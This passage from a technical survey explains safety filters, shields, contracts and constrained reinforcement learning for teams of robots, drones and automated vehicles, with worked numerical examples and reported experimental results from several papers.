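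The robots don't need to exchange proposals if each has a fixed share of the 1 m/s. With equal shares, each may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. The table compares this with the joint program, giving the speeds of robots A and B towards each other in m/s, with a minus sign for a retreat:

| Proposed (A, B) | Joint program | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
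| 2, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

In the middle row, the proposed speeds already satisfy the condition, but equal shares halve A's speed because A can't use B's half. In the bottom row, the joint program makes the stationary robot back away so that the moving one brakes less, while equal shares put all the braking on the moving robot.

### Choosing the shares

Any split works as long as the shares add up to one. Some filters for robot teams divide the allowance in proportion to acceleration limits. If A can accelerate and brake at 3 m/s² and B at 1 m/s², an allowed closing speed of 1 m/s is split into 0.75 m/s for A and 0.25 m/s for B. When the condition requires braking, A does three quarters of it because it can brake harder.

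Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, base the shares on which vehicle is approaching the other. Vehicle $i$ gets the share

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}+\ell}{f_{ij}+f_{ji}+2\ell}$$

where $f_{ij}$ is how far vehicle $j$ lies ahead of $i$ (zero if it lies behind) and $\ell$ is 4.6 m, the length of a car. If one car follows another with their centres 10 m apart, the rear car gets 76% of the allowance and the front car 24%. An equal split would waste much of the allowance on the front car, which is driving away and can't use it.

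Shares can also be learned, for example by fitting them to recordings of people so that a robot gives way about as much as a person would in the same position. Learned shares can't break the safety condition if the second is always one minus the first. But if two robots learn their shares separately and both arrive at 0.7, each can respect its own limit while the pair closes at 1.4 m/s.

### Shields for teams

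When agents choose from a short list of actions, a filter called a shield can list the permitted joint actions for each state. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) compute a shield by solving a two-player game between the whole team and the environment. They write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for expressing time relations such as "never" and "until". The calculation needs only a coarse model of the world. For example, preventing collisions between two agents requires only the distance between them and how each pair of moves changes it.

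In one example, two agents stand next to each other in a row of six cells. The left agent proposes to stay and the right one proposes to move left, which would make them collide. The shield makes both stay, and the right agent receives a penalty so that it learns to stop proposing the move. When several corrections are possible, the shield picks one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

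The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost ten million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute a joint shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield. An agent can cross a border between blocks only if the shields on both sides allow it.

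In two navigation tasks with four agents each, agents with factored shields had no collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. In separate tests on four grid maps, raising the penalty for collisions instead of using shields didn't reliably prevent them, and on two of the maps, agents using a basic learning algorithm stopped pursuing their targets.

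Even factored shields need communication while the agents are running. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis remove this need by splitting a joint shield into individual ones in advance. For each state, their algorithm starts from one safe joint action. It then checks each agent's other actions one at a time, and permits an action only if every combination with the other agents' already permitted actions is safe.

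Suppose two robots stand at a doorway that is wide enough for one. Each can enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both entering. The algorithm might start by permitting both robots only to wait. It can then permit robot 1 to enter, because robot 2 can still only wait. It can't also permit robot 2 to enter, because both might enter at once. Robot 1 now has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way, and robot 2 must wait even when robot 1 doesn't need the doorway. If the algorithm had considered robot 2 first, robot 2 would have the right of way.

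The agents must also be able to tell which state their shields are in without seeing each other's actions, so the algorithm rejects any action that would make that state ambiguous. Melcer and colleagues prove that the individual shields enforce the same safety rule as the joint one. In their experiments, agents with individual shields performed about as well as those with a joint shield. The method needs every agent to observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) try to remove this restriction in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. The original method also needs a model and a safety rule. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers learn a shield without being given either.

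### Contracts between agents

A right of way is a simple contract, because one agent can rely on the other to wait. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses contracts for a line of ten cars. The front car drives unpredictably, and each of the nine automated cars behind it must stay more than 0 and less than 200 m from the car ahead.

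Computing each car's shield in isolation doesn't work, because a car in the middle can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and a damaged car comes to an uncontrolled halt and can no longer keep its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore use assume-guarantee reasoning. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that it won't hit the next car. They compute the next car's shield assuming this guarantee holds, and continue up the line.

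Splitting the problem this way greatly reduces computation time. With three cars and the maximum distance reduced to 50 m, a joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while a distributed one took 3 seconds. At the full 200 m, the researchers stopped the joint calculation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine automated cars can use copies of it.

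The reasoning is sound because each car relies only on guarantees from cars behind it. If two agents each relied on the other, a careless proof could be circular. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) permits mutual reliance by checking the whole contract at once. The check starts with all states in which no agent has broken a rule, then repeatedly deletes any state from which the agents, choosing independently from their permitted actions, can't be sure of reaching a remaining state. The contract is valid if the starting state remains and the individual rules together imply the shared safety rule.

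One test uses a game called Pressure Plate, in which two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the holders were free to leave at any time, the runner could never safely enter a doorway. The contract requires both holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

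In three of the six test environments, including Pressure Plate, the chosen safety rule couldn't be split into individual shields without contracts. In the others, contracts increased the team's reward to nearly that of a shielded team under central control. The computer searches a limited list of candidate contracts, and learning then favours those that earn the most reward. The team therefore can't learn the best safe behaviour if no contract on the list permits it.

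### Deadlock

A team can stay safe without completing its task. If the two robots on the track each need to get past the other, the barrier condition lets them approach each other, but more and more slowly. After five seconds they are 2.007 m apart, and neither will ever reach its destination. One of them would have to back up, but a filter that makes the smallest change to each proposed action won't make either robot do so.

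Factored shields can cause a similar problem at their borders. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe one agent following another across a border. The shield for the block they are leaving has no information about the next block. Because the leading agent might be refused entry, the shield holds the following agent back even when the way ahead is clear.

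Xiao and colleagues let shields merge when agents come close together and split when they move apart. A merged shield covers both agents, so it can allow moves that separate shields would block. But if the whole team gathers in one place, the shields merge into a single joint shield, which takes a lot of computation. To compute shields fast enough, Xiao and colleagues look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Brorholt and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee permanent safety.

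### Conflicting constraints and layered safety

Suppose a third robot, C, joins the track, with B in the middle and 3 m from each neighbour. If A and C both drive towards B at 2 m/s, B must move away from A at 1 m/s and away from C at 1 m/s. These directions are opposite, so B can satisfy either constraint alone but not both.

Control theorists use the term "leaky corner" for states that lie inside the safe set of every pair of agents but outside the safe set of the whole group. Choi and colleagues show that cooperation doesn't always help in these states. Their example has three air taxis, which can't stop in mid-air and can turn only slowly. The taxis start in states that are safe for each pair, and all try to avoid each other, but two of them still come too close. Computing the group's safe set directly would require a grid over the states of all three aircraft, which is far too large.

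Layered safety aims to keep agents out of such situations. It uses two value functions for each pair of agents. One assumes that both try to avoid a collision, and the other assumes that one of them acts in the worst possible way. The worst-case function gives a conflict range, the distance beyond which a neighbour can't force a violation. An agent can provably avoid all its neighbours if each pair is safe when both cooperate and no more than one neighbour is within the conflict range. The agent cooperates with that neighbour, and the others can keep clear on their own.

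The method has three layers:

- A policy trained with multi-agent RL steers towards the goal. In training, it receives a penalty for each approaching neighbour inside the conflict range, but only when at least two neighbours are inside.
- A prioritization module picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, with which a collision is most urgent.
- A safety filter solves the quadratic program for that pair.

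The proof covers one agent and its neighbours. It doesn't rule out two neighbours colliding with each other as they avoid that agent, so the formal guarantee extends only to pairs.

In simulated air taxi traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, the method made travel much faster but did not always make it much safer. With eight routes merging into one, mean travel time fell from 676 to 451 seconds compared with a policy trained without safety information. The share of recorded data in which aircraft were too close fell from 0.055% to 0.021%. With 16 aircraft on two crossing routes, travel time fell from 987 to 661 seconds, but the share of violations barely changed, from 0.058% to 0.056%.

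Choi and colleagues also flew three small drones through two shared waypoints. With the layered method, the drones finished in about 13 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, they took 25 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint and it had to come round again. Training without the filter can therefore waste time in flight, but a single pair of flights is little evidence of how often that happens.

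### Learned graph barriers

A neural network can learn one barrier function for an agent and all its nearby neighbours, instead of a separate one for each pair. The input is a graph, with agents as nodes and links between those close enough to observe each other. Every agent runs the same network on its own neighbourhood, so a designer can train it with a few agents and use it with many more. Xu and colleagues note that these barrier functions scale to more than a thousand agents.

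However, nobody has verified these learned barriers, so they could be wrong in states that training didn't cover, just as a learned safety value could. Choi and colleagues add that a learned barrier has no deterministic guarantee because the training problem is nonconvex and the optimizer may settle on a poor solution. They also note that the research on graph barriers doesn't explicitly examine how the network handles several constraints at once.

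The layered method was compared with DG-PPO, which learns a graph barrier and a policy together without a model of the dynamics. Both methods trained with four simulated drones. In a test with four drones, DG-PPO had near-collisions in 0.04% of the recorded data. With eight drones starting and finishing in two parallel lines, the figure rose to 9.1%, while the layered method had none. This shows that a barrier can become unreliable when it runs on a larger team. The comparison favored the layered method, which knew the drones' exact dynamics, and it didn't include the graph barriers that run with a thousand agents.

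### When no permitted action is left

The barrier condition can also become impossible to satisfy with just two agents. Suppose robot A keeps driving toward robot B at 2 m/s, and B can reverse at no more than 1.5 m/s. When they are 3 m apart, B retreats at 1 m/s, but it has to speed up as the gap shrinks. After about 0.7 seconds, the robots are 2.5 m apart and B is reversing at its top speed. About a second later, the gap falls below 2 m.

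Cars have this problem even when the obstacle stands still. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a stopped car, can brake at 6 m/s², and chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. It needs about 16 m to stop. A discrete barrier condition might let the margin shrink by up to 20% per step. The car covers 1.4 m in each step, so the condition doesn't require braking until the margin is down to about 7 m, when the car can no longer stop in time.

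Xu and colleagues call a filter recursively feasible if it can always find a permitted action at the next step. They achieve this with the Backup-Horizon barrier function, which looks ahead until every vehicle has stopped. In the prediction, each vehicle brakes as hard as it can while steering along the centre of its route. The backup value $B$ is the smallest margin at any point in this prediction, counting the distances between vehicles and to the edges of the lane. The filter requires

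$$B(x_{k+1}) \ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the value that the vehicles may use up in one step. As in model predictive shielding, the filter checks a proposed action by simulating it for one step, followed by braking.

For the car approaching the stopped one, $B$ is the margin minus the 16 m needed to stop. At constant speed, $B$ falls by 1.4 m per step, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the filter starts to slow the car when $B$ reaches 7 m. The car is then 23 m from the obstacle, instead of the 7 m it would be if $B$ were the margin alone.

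At least one action is always permitted, because full braking follows the path already predicted. The smallest margin on the rest of that path can't be less than $B(x_k)$, so braking satisfies the condition whenever $B(x_k)$ is at least zero. Any other permitted action also leads to a state where $B$ is at least zero, so braking is permitted there too. If all vehicles brake together, they satisfy every constraint at once, so the constraints can't conflict as they did for robot B in the middle of the track.

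### Splitting the condition between vehicles

Each vehicle has to choose its own action without knowing what the others will choose. Two vehicles' contributions to the change in distance between them add up in continuous time, but not over a finite step. Suppose two vehicles, treated as points, are 3 m apart, and each moves 0.5 m towards the other and 1 m to the same side. Each is now 2.69 m from where the other was, a loss of 0.31 m, but the actual distance between them is 2 m, a loss of 1 m. If the distance were allowed to shrink by 0.62 m, each vehicle could calculate that it had stayed within its half of that allowance while together they exceeded it.

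Xu and colleagues fix this by measuring both movements along the same line. For each future moment, both vehicles calculate where each would be if both braked, and the direction in which those positions are separated. Each vehicle may use only its share of the spare distance in that direction. In the two-point example, each would count a loss of 0.5 m, which correctly adds up to 1 m. Since vehicles are rectangles that turn, the limit applies to all four corners.

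The vehicles need only one broadcast per step, containing their states and routes. Each vehicle then solves a small quadratic program with approximate constraints and checks the result against the exact constraints. If the result still fails after repairs, the vehicle brakes. The calculation took 12.6 milliseconds per step in the main test, well within the 100 milliseconds available. A version that planned for all vehicles together was too slow with 20 or more vehicles.

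### Reward, filter and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues use the function at three stages of a driving policy's development. During initial training, they use it as a reward that penalizes any action after which braking would no longer keep the vehicles safe. Without a filter, policies trained this way had 0.05 collisions per km on the simulated training map, compared with 0.71 for policies trained with a one-step barrier reward. On a map not used in training, the policies trained with the function had 0.59 collisions per km, so they still needed a filter there.

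To test the filter, the researchers took ten deliberately unsafe policies and ran them 60 times on two maps, a roundabout and an intersection. The table shows some of the filters they compared. The third column counts runs in which full braking by all vehicles would at some point have violated a margin, so the safety argument no longer held:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs without the guarantee | Switches to braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
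|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step condition | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Backup-Horizon with a simple half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Backup-Horizon | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Looking ahead to a standstill prevents the collisions. Model predictive shielding, which either accepts an action or replaces it with braking, was as safe as the Backup-Horizon filter and let almost as many vehicles through. The filter's advantage is that it usually makes a small correction, whereas shielding switched to braking about 20 times as often.

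The third use is fine-tuning, where the filter corrects the policy's actions during further training and the policy receives a penalty for each correction. The policies had no collisions during this training. In later tests without the filter, they had 0.04 collisions per km, down from 0.89.

### The roundabout test

Xu and colleagues also compared filtered policies with recordings of human drivers at a roundabout in Aachen, Germany. They selected periods when only cars and vans were present, which gave them 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving. In the simulation, they replaced each vehicle with an automated one that entered at the same time, place and speed and followed the same route. The test therefore compares human traffic with a simulation of cooperating automated vehicles, none of which had to deal with a human driver.

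The median travel time fell 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and no vehicles collided. About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles merged into the ring. Only 2.0% of the automated vehicles stopped before entering, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers.

Part of the gain comes from the filter having no right-of-way rule. Human drivers give way to traffic already in the roundabout, but the filter permits any entry that it can prove safe. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering first when the next circulating car was 3.9 seconds away, while automated vehicles had the same chance at 1.4 seconds. In one case, a circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

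The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety, because the simulation used the same equations of motion as the filter's predictions. The safety proof assumes that these equations are exact, and it covers only the moments at which the filter acts, 0.1 seconds apart. It also assumes that the vehicles start in a state from which braking would keep them all safe, that every vehicle cooperates, and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. At 50 km/h, a position received one step late is off by 1.4 m, while the filter keeps vehicles only 10 cm apart. Pedestrians and cyclists don't broadcast their routes, and a human driver might not brake when the filter predicts they will. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic and tests on physical vehicles to future work.

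## Reinforcement learning for teams under safety constraints

A safety filter corrects actions that a policy has already proposed, but researchers also try to train policies that propose safe actions in the first place. Most of this work deals with cooperative teams, in which all agents share one reward. Older methods limit a team's average cost over an episode, while newer ones require a non-negative margin at every step.

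### Putting a price on violations

Most expected-cost methods turn the constraint into a price. If $J(\pi)$ is the team's expected reward, $C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the budget, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$, which can't be negative, is the reward the team loses for each unit of cost. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the agents face an ordinary RL problem in which each step pays $r-\lambda c$. After each round of training, the learner measures the cost and updates the multiplier with step size $\eta$:

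$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-d)\}$$

Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, the current policies cause 0.3, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. The penalty per collision then rises by $0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.1$, and it keeps rising until the collision rate falls to the limit. Researchers call this alternation between updating the policies and updating the penalty a primal-dual method.

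*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) derives what the update guarantees. Each new multiplier is at least $\lambda_k+\eta(C(\pi_k)-d)$, so adding up $K$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(C(\pi_k)-d\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of updates, the right side shrinks to zero and the average cost over training ends up within the budget. But this doesn't guarantee that any particular policy is within the budget, including the last one, which people usually deploy.

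The team also has to decide who keeps track of the multiplier, which is the penalty weight on the safety cost. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), the whole team has one cost and one budget, so an agent can't tell from the cost alone whether it caused a violation. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier, which rises and falls with that agent's collisions. The proof relies on the agents being interchangeable, so that their multipliers stay close. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), agents exchange messages with their neighbours to agree on a multiplier, and more rounds of messages reduce the violation.

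### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Two algorithms from *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) became the standard baselines. Both use centralized training with decentralized execution, in which the learner has information about all agents during training but each agent later acts on its own observations.

MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for safety costs, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, to PPO, a popular RL algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update. MACPO doesn't use a fixed penalty weight. Its agents update one after another, and each looks for the small policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated safety cost within its limit. If no small change can keep the cost within the limit, the agent takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce the cost.

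In theory, MACPO improves the reward and satisfies the constraints at every iteration. The practical algorithm has to estimate both from samples and approximate them near the current policy, so an update can still violate the constraints. Gu and colleagues note that MAPPO-Lagrangian is faster on most difficult tasks and easier to implement, but doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met. Li and Azizan point out that MACPO's proof doesn't establish that the policies converge. In the 2021 tests on simulated robots, both algorithms were much safer than unconstrained ones and earned comparable rewards.

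### Why a price can fail for a team

Primal-dual methods have a solid theoretical basis for a single agent. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that optimizing with the best Lagrange multiplier gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. For teams, the two values can differ by an amount called the duality gap.

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give a small example with two agents who choose once between two options and share this reward:

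| | Agent 2 takes option 1 | Agent 2 takes option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes option 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes option 2 | 2 | 4 |

The team incurs a cost of 1 if both agents take option 2, and its expected cost must not exceed 1/2. The agents can randomize, but only independently. Their best policy is for each to take option 2 with probability $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$. They then take it together half the time, and the expected reward is about 3.09.

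No price leads the agents there. With price $\lambda$, both taking option 2 is worth $4-\lambda$ and both taking option 1 is worth 3, so they should always take option 2 if the price is below 1 and always option 1 if it is above 1. With a step size of 0.6, the price starts at 0, climbs to 0.9 in three updates and then alternates between 1.2 and 0.9. The team therefore alternates between always taking option 2, which breaks the constraint, and always taking option 1, which satisfies it. Its average cost over training approaches 1/2, as guaranteed, but a team deployed with the policy from a round in which both agents take option 2 has twice the permitted cost.

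The agents could do better by sharing a coin flip. If both took option 2 on heads and option 1 on tails, they would earn 3.5 on average and meet the budget exactly. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show that, in general, a gap exists exactly when every optimal joint policy requires the agents to coordinate their random choices.

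A single agent's problem is a linear program over how often it takes each action in each state. For a team, requiring the agents to act independently adds quadratic equations, and Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that solves the resulting problem in polynomial time. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that teams have no gap, but its proof requires the set of policies to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two permitted joint policies. Independent agents can't form all of these mixtures without the coin.

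Chen and colleagues also calculate how the duality gap affects the primal-dual method. The bound on the method's constraint violation, weighted by the largest multipliers the algorithm allows, shrinks during training to twice the duality gap instead of to zero. In one of their examples the gap is 3/4, and every policy the method produces is infeasible even if the learner makes no errors.

Their alternative replaces the multiplier with a check of the safety constraints at each step. If a constraint is violated by more than a set tolerance, the agents update their policies to reduce the violation. Otherwise, they update them to increase the reward. In the example with the gap of 3/4, this method gets close to the best policy when it starts from a suitable one. But Chen and colleagues construct a second example in which the primal-dual method finds the optimum in one iteration, while the alternative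 never satisfies the constraint from certain starting policies.

### Learning in turns

Alatur and colleagues prove convergence by restricting both the type of game and the way agents learn. They study constrained Markov potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward when only that agent changes its policy. Every cooperative game is a potential game, with the shared reward as its potential, and so are some traffic games in which drivers have different goals.

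The agents start from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. Each agent then finds its best permitted policy while the others keep theirs fixed, which is a single-agent problem without a duality gap. The agent with the most to gain adopts its new policy, and the process repeats until no agent can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

This process has to stop. If each agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the potential can rise by at most $nH$ in total for $n$ agents and $H$ steps. Each change raises it by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so there can be at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ changes, or 240 for two agents, six steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

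The result is a generalized Nash equilibrium, though not always a good one. If both agents in the two-option example start with option 1, neither gains by switching alone, and they stay at a reward of 3 instead of 3.09.

In a test on a 4×4 grid, two agents shared a start and a target and were allowed to collide with probability at most 0.1. They had no collisions at first, but as they learned, their collision probability rose to almost 0.1. One of the policies that solve the version of the problem that penalizes collisions instead of limiting their probability has a collision in every episode.

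The safe start is essential because the agents can get stuck in an unsafe joint policy if the updates are allowed to violate the constraints slightly. The method also needs many samples if the agents don't know the environment. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving $\varepsilon$ takes about eight times as many samples when a simulator can restart from any state, and up to 32 times as many when the agents must explore safely by acting. Safe exploration also requires every agent to have a policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin, whatever permitted policies the others use.

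Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that agents can converge to an approximate equilibrium without taking turns, although every agent must see the shared state and the constraints must meet technical conditions. According to *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), the need for access to the full state is the main obstacle to using such methods in large networks. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, describes a 2024 extension by Das and Eksin to games with only an approximate potential.

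### Safe at the start, unsafe later

An expected-cost budget limits the expected cost of a whole trip, calculated at its start. The follower that keeps 10 m behind every leader meets its budget at the start, but it is certain to collide once it is behind a leader that brakes hard.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for a single agent. After every history that can occur, the expected cost of the rest of the run must stay within a limit set for the current state. The policy may then need memory. In one example, a machine starts in one of two states and always moves to the same third state, where a risky action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on later cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A policy based only on the current state must always avoid the risky action, while one that also uses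 the starting state can take it half the time.

Gan and Mandal prove that finding a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time, one that violates each limit only slightly. The limits still apply to expected costs, so individual collisions remain possible.

### Dual policy iteration

Li and Azizan require a non-negative margin $g$ at every step. The team must therefore stay inside a controlled invariant set, which the agents have to find together. Their method gives each agent a safety policy whose only objective is to prevent violations and a task policy whose objective is the reward.

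The value of a joint safety policy is

$$V_h^{\pi_h}(x)=\inf_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\,g(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state after $t$ steps and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. Every margin keeps its sign, so the value is negative exactly when the team will violate the constraint at some point. This avoids a weakness of the discounted equation in the reachability calculation, which could make a doomed cart look safe.

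This form of the discount has a different weakness, which matters when a neural network has to learn the value. Discounted margins approach zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. If $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a violation of −1 after 50 steps gives a value of about −0.005. An exact calculation can distinguish this from 0, but a network's error could be larger than the difference. Li and Azizan note that their method also works with other forms of the discount.

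Each iteration has four steps:

1. The agents evaluate their joint safety policy and take turns improving it.
2. States from which this policy never violates the constraint form the current safe set.
3. Outside the set, and in states that have just joined it, the task policy copies the safety policy.
4. Inside the set, the agents take turns improving the task policy. Each picks the action with the highest long-run team reward among those that lead to a state in the set.

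Updating agents one at a time keeps the calculation manageable. If $n$ agents have $C$ actions each, a joint search compares $C^n$ combinations in every state, while agents that update in turn compare only $Cn$ actions. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 50 actions instead of almost ten million combinations.

Agents update their policies in turn, and each must leave the next one a safe action. For example, the two robots at the doorway must not both enter, and their joint safety policy might be for both to wait. The task policy starts as a copy of this safety policy. Robot 1 updates first and can enter, because robot 2 is waiting. When robot 2 updates, it can still safely wait, so it has at least one permitted action. In general, an agent's existing action remains permitted because every agent that updated earlier had to keep the joint action safe. As with the individual shields,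 the order of updates can determine which agent gives way.

The convergence proof deals first with safety, then with reward. An agent changes its safety policy only if the joint safety value doesn't fall, so the safe set never shrinks. The value also has an upper limit, so it converges. At that point no agent can improve safety by changing only its own policy, which makes the joint safety policy a Nash equilibrium. Once the safe set is fixed, the same argument applies to the reward. The task policies converge to a generalized Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy without leaving the safe set.

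The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact calculations and deterministic dynamics. Li and Azizan explain how to extend it to random dynamics by using the worst next state that could occur. The policies also take the full state as input, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that see only their own surroundings.

### A team that can't escape alone

The equilibrium guarantees only that no single agent can improve on it. Suppose two robots are carrying a long beam and a vehicle is about to hit it. If both stay, the vehicle clips the beam. If only one moves, they drop it. If both move, they get clear. The resulting safety margins are:

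| | Robot 2 stays | Robot 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 stays | −1 | −2 |
| Robot 1 moves | −2 | +1 |

If the safety policy starts with both robots staying, robot 1 compares −1 with −2 and stays, and robot 2 does the same. Neither robot ever changes its action, although a safe joint action exists. A joint search would find it by comparing four combinations.

The outcome depends on the starting policy and the order of updates. If both robots start by moving, they keep moving. If only robot 1 starts by moving and robot 2 updates first, robot 2 joins it and makes the team safe. If robot 1 updates first, it goes back to staying.

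The stronger standard, which Li and Azizan call team optimality, is the best result over all joint policies. They use the weaker one because team optimality usually requires convexity or a search over joint actions. The set their method finds is therefore safe but may be too small. It leaves out the state with the beam, so the method treats that state as if it had no escape. The task policy copies the safety policy there, and both robots stay where they are.

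Random behaviour could help, because if robot 2 moved more than a quarter of the time, robot 1 would have a better average margin by moving too. But in the neural version of the method, the safety policies are deterministic, and each agent updates its own policy against the others' current choices.

### The MADAC experiments

The neural version, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), replaces the exact values and policies with networks. It can't list the safe actions when actions are continuous, so it goes back to using multipliers, one for each agent. Each multiplier responds to the average learned safety value over a batch of states. If the network overestimates safety in some of those states, the average can meet the constraint despite violations in others. Li and Azizan state that MADAC doesn't in general inherit the strict convergence guarantees.

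They tested it on three simulated robots, each split between agents in two ways. The agents control joints of the same body, so the tests measure coordination within a robot instead of collision avoidance between robots:

| Robot | Agents × joints each | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2×3, 3×2 | Torso angle within ±0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2×3, 3×2 | Torso height 1.0 to 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
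| Ant | 2×4, 4×2 | Torso height 0.2 to 1.0, limited tilt, no contact with zigzag walls |

Li and Azizan ran every algorithm with five random seeds and presented the results as learning curves. Two unconstrained algorithms, HAPPO and HASAC, violated the limits heavily in all six settings. MADAC earned much higher rewards than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but less safe on the other two robots. MACPO didn't reach zero violations even on HalfCheetah, the simplest robot. On Ant, MADAC earned about as much as HASAC with far fewer violations.

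Some of the gain in reward may come from the underlying algorithm. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses old data, while the two safe baselines learn only from fresh data. On Ant, MADAC also achieved far more reward than HAPPO, which has no constraints limiting its reward but learns from fresh data like the baselines. Testing MADAC without the separate safety policies would show how much they contribute.

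Training was not safe, because on HalfCheetah, agents trained with MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian first learned to run too fast and only later slowed down to respect the limit. MACPO had fewer violations early in training.

### Targets instead of prices

The epigraph form avoids the multiplier altogether. It sets a target $z$ for the task cost, such as travel time, and gives the policy one number to minimize:

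$$\min_{\pi}\ \max\{\,\text{worst violation}(\pi),\ \text{task cost}(\pi)-z\,\}$$

The worst violation is the smallest margin with its sign reversed, so a negative value is safe. If the minimum is zero or less, some policy is both safe and within the target $z$. The policy for the smallest such $z$ solves the constrained problem.

Suppose a team has three routes to choose from:

| Route | Task cost | Worst violation | Score with $z=4$ | Score with $z=5$ | Score with $z=10$ |
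|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 5 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Long detour | 8 | −1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

No route safely achieves a target of 4. The best safe route is the detour, which achieves 5. With a looser target of 10, the long detour has the lowest score because the target leaves room for a larger margin.

The epigraph form has no duality gap. In Alatur and colleagues' two-option game, the highest target reward the agents can reach within their budget is 3.09, so an exact search would find the policy that no Lagrange multiplier can produce. Searching over independent policies is still difficult, though, and a learner may settle on a poor one. Def-MARL, which Songyuan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the epigraph form to teams. It trains the policies centrally for many values of $z$, and each agent then chooses its own $z$ when it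 acts.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with learned graph barriers, such as DG-PPO, perform well though they lack a formal guarantee. A 2025 hierarchical method with analytical barrier functions did worse than DG-PPO on the same benchmarks. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the quadratic program that the hierarchical method must solve at every step.

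### Constraint manifolds

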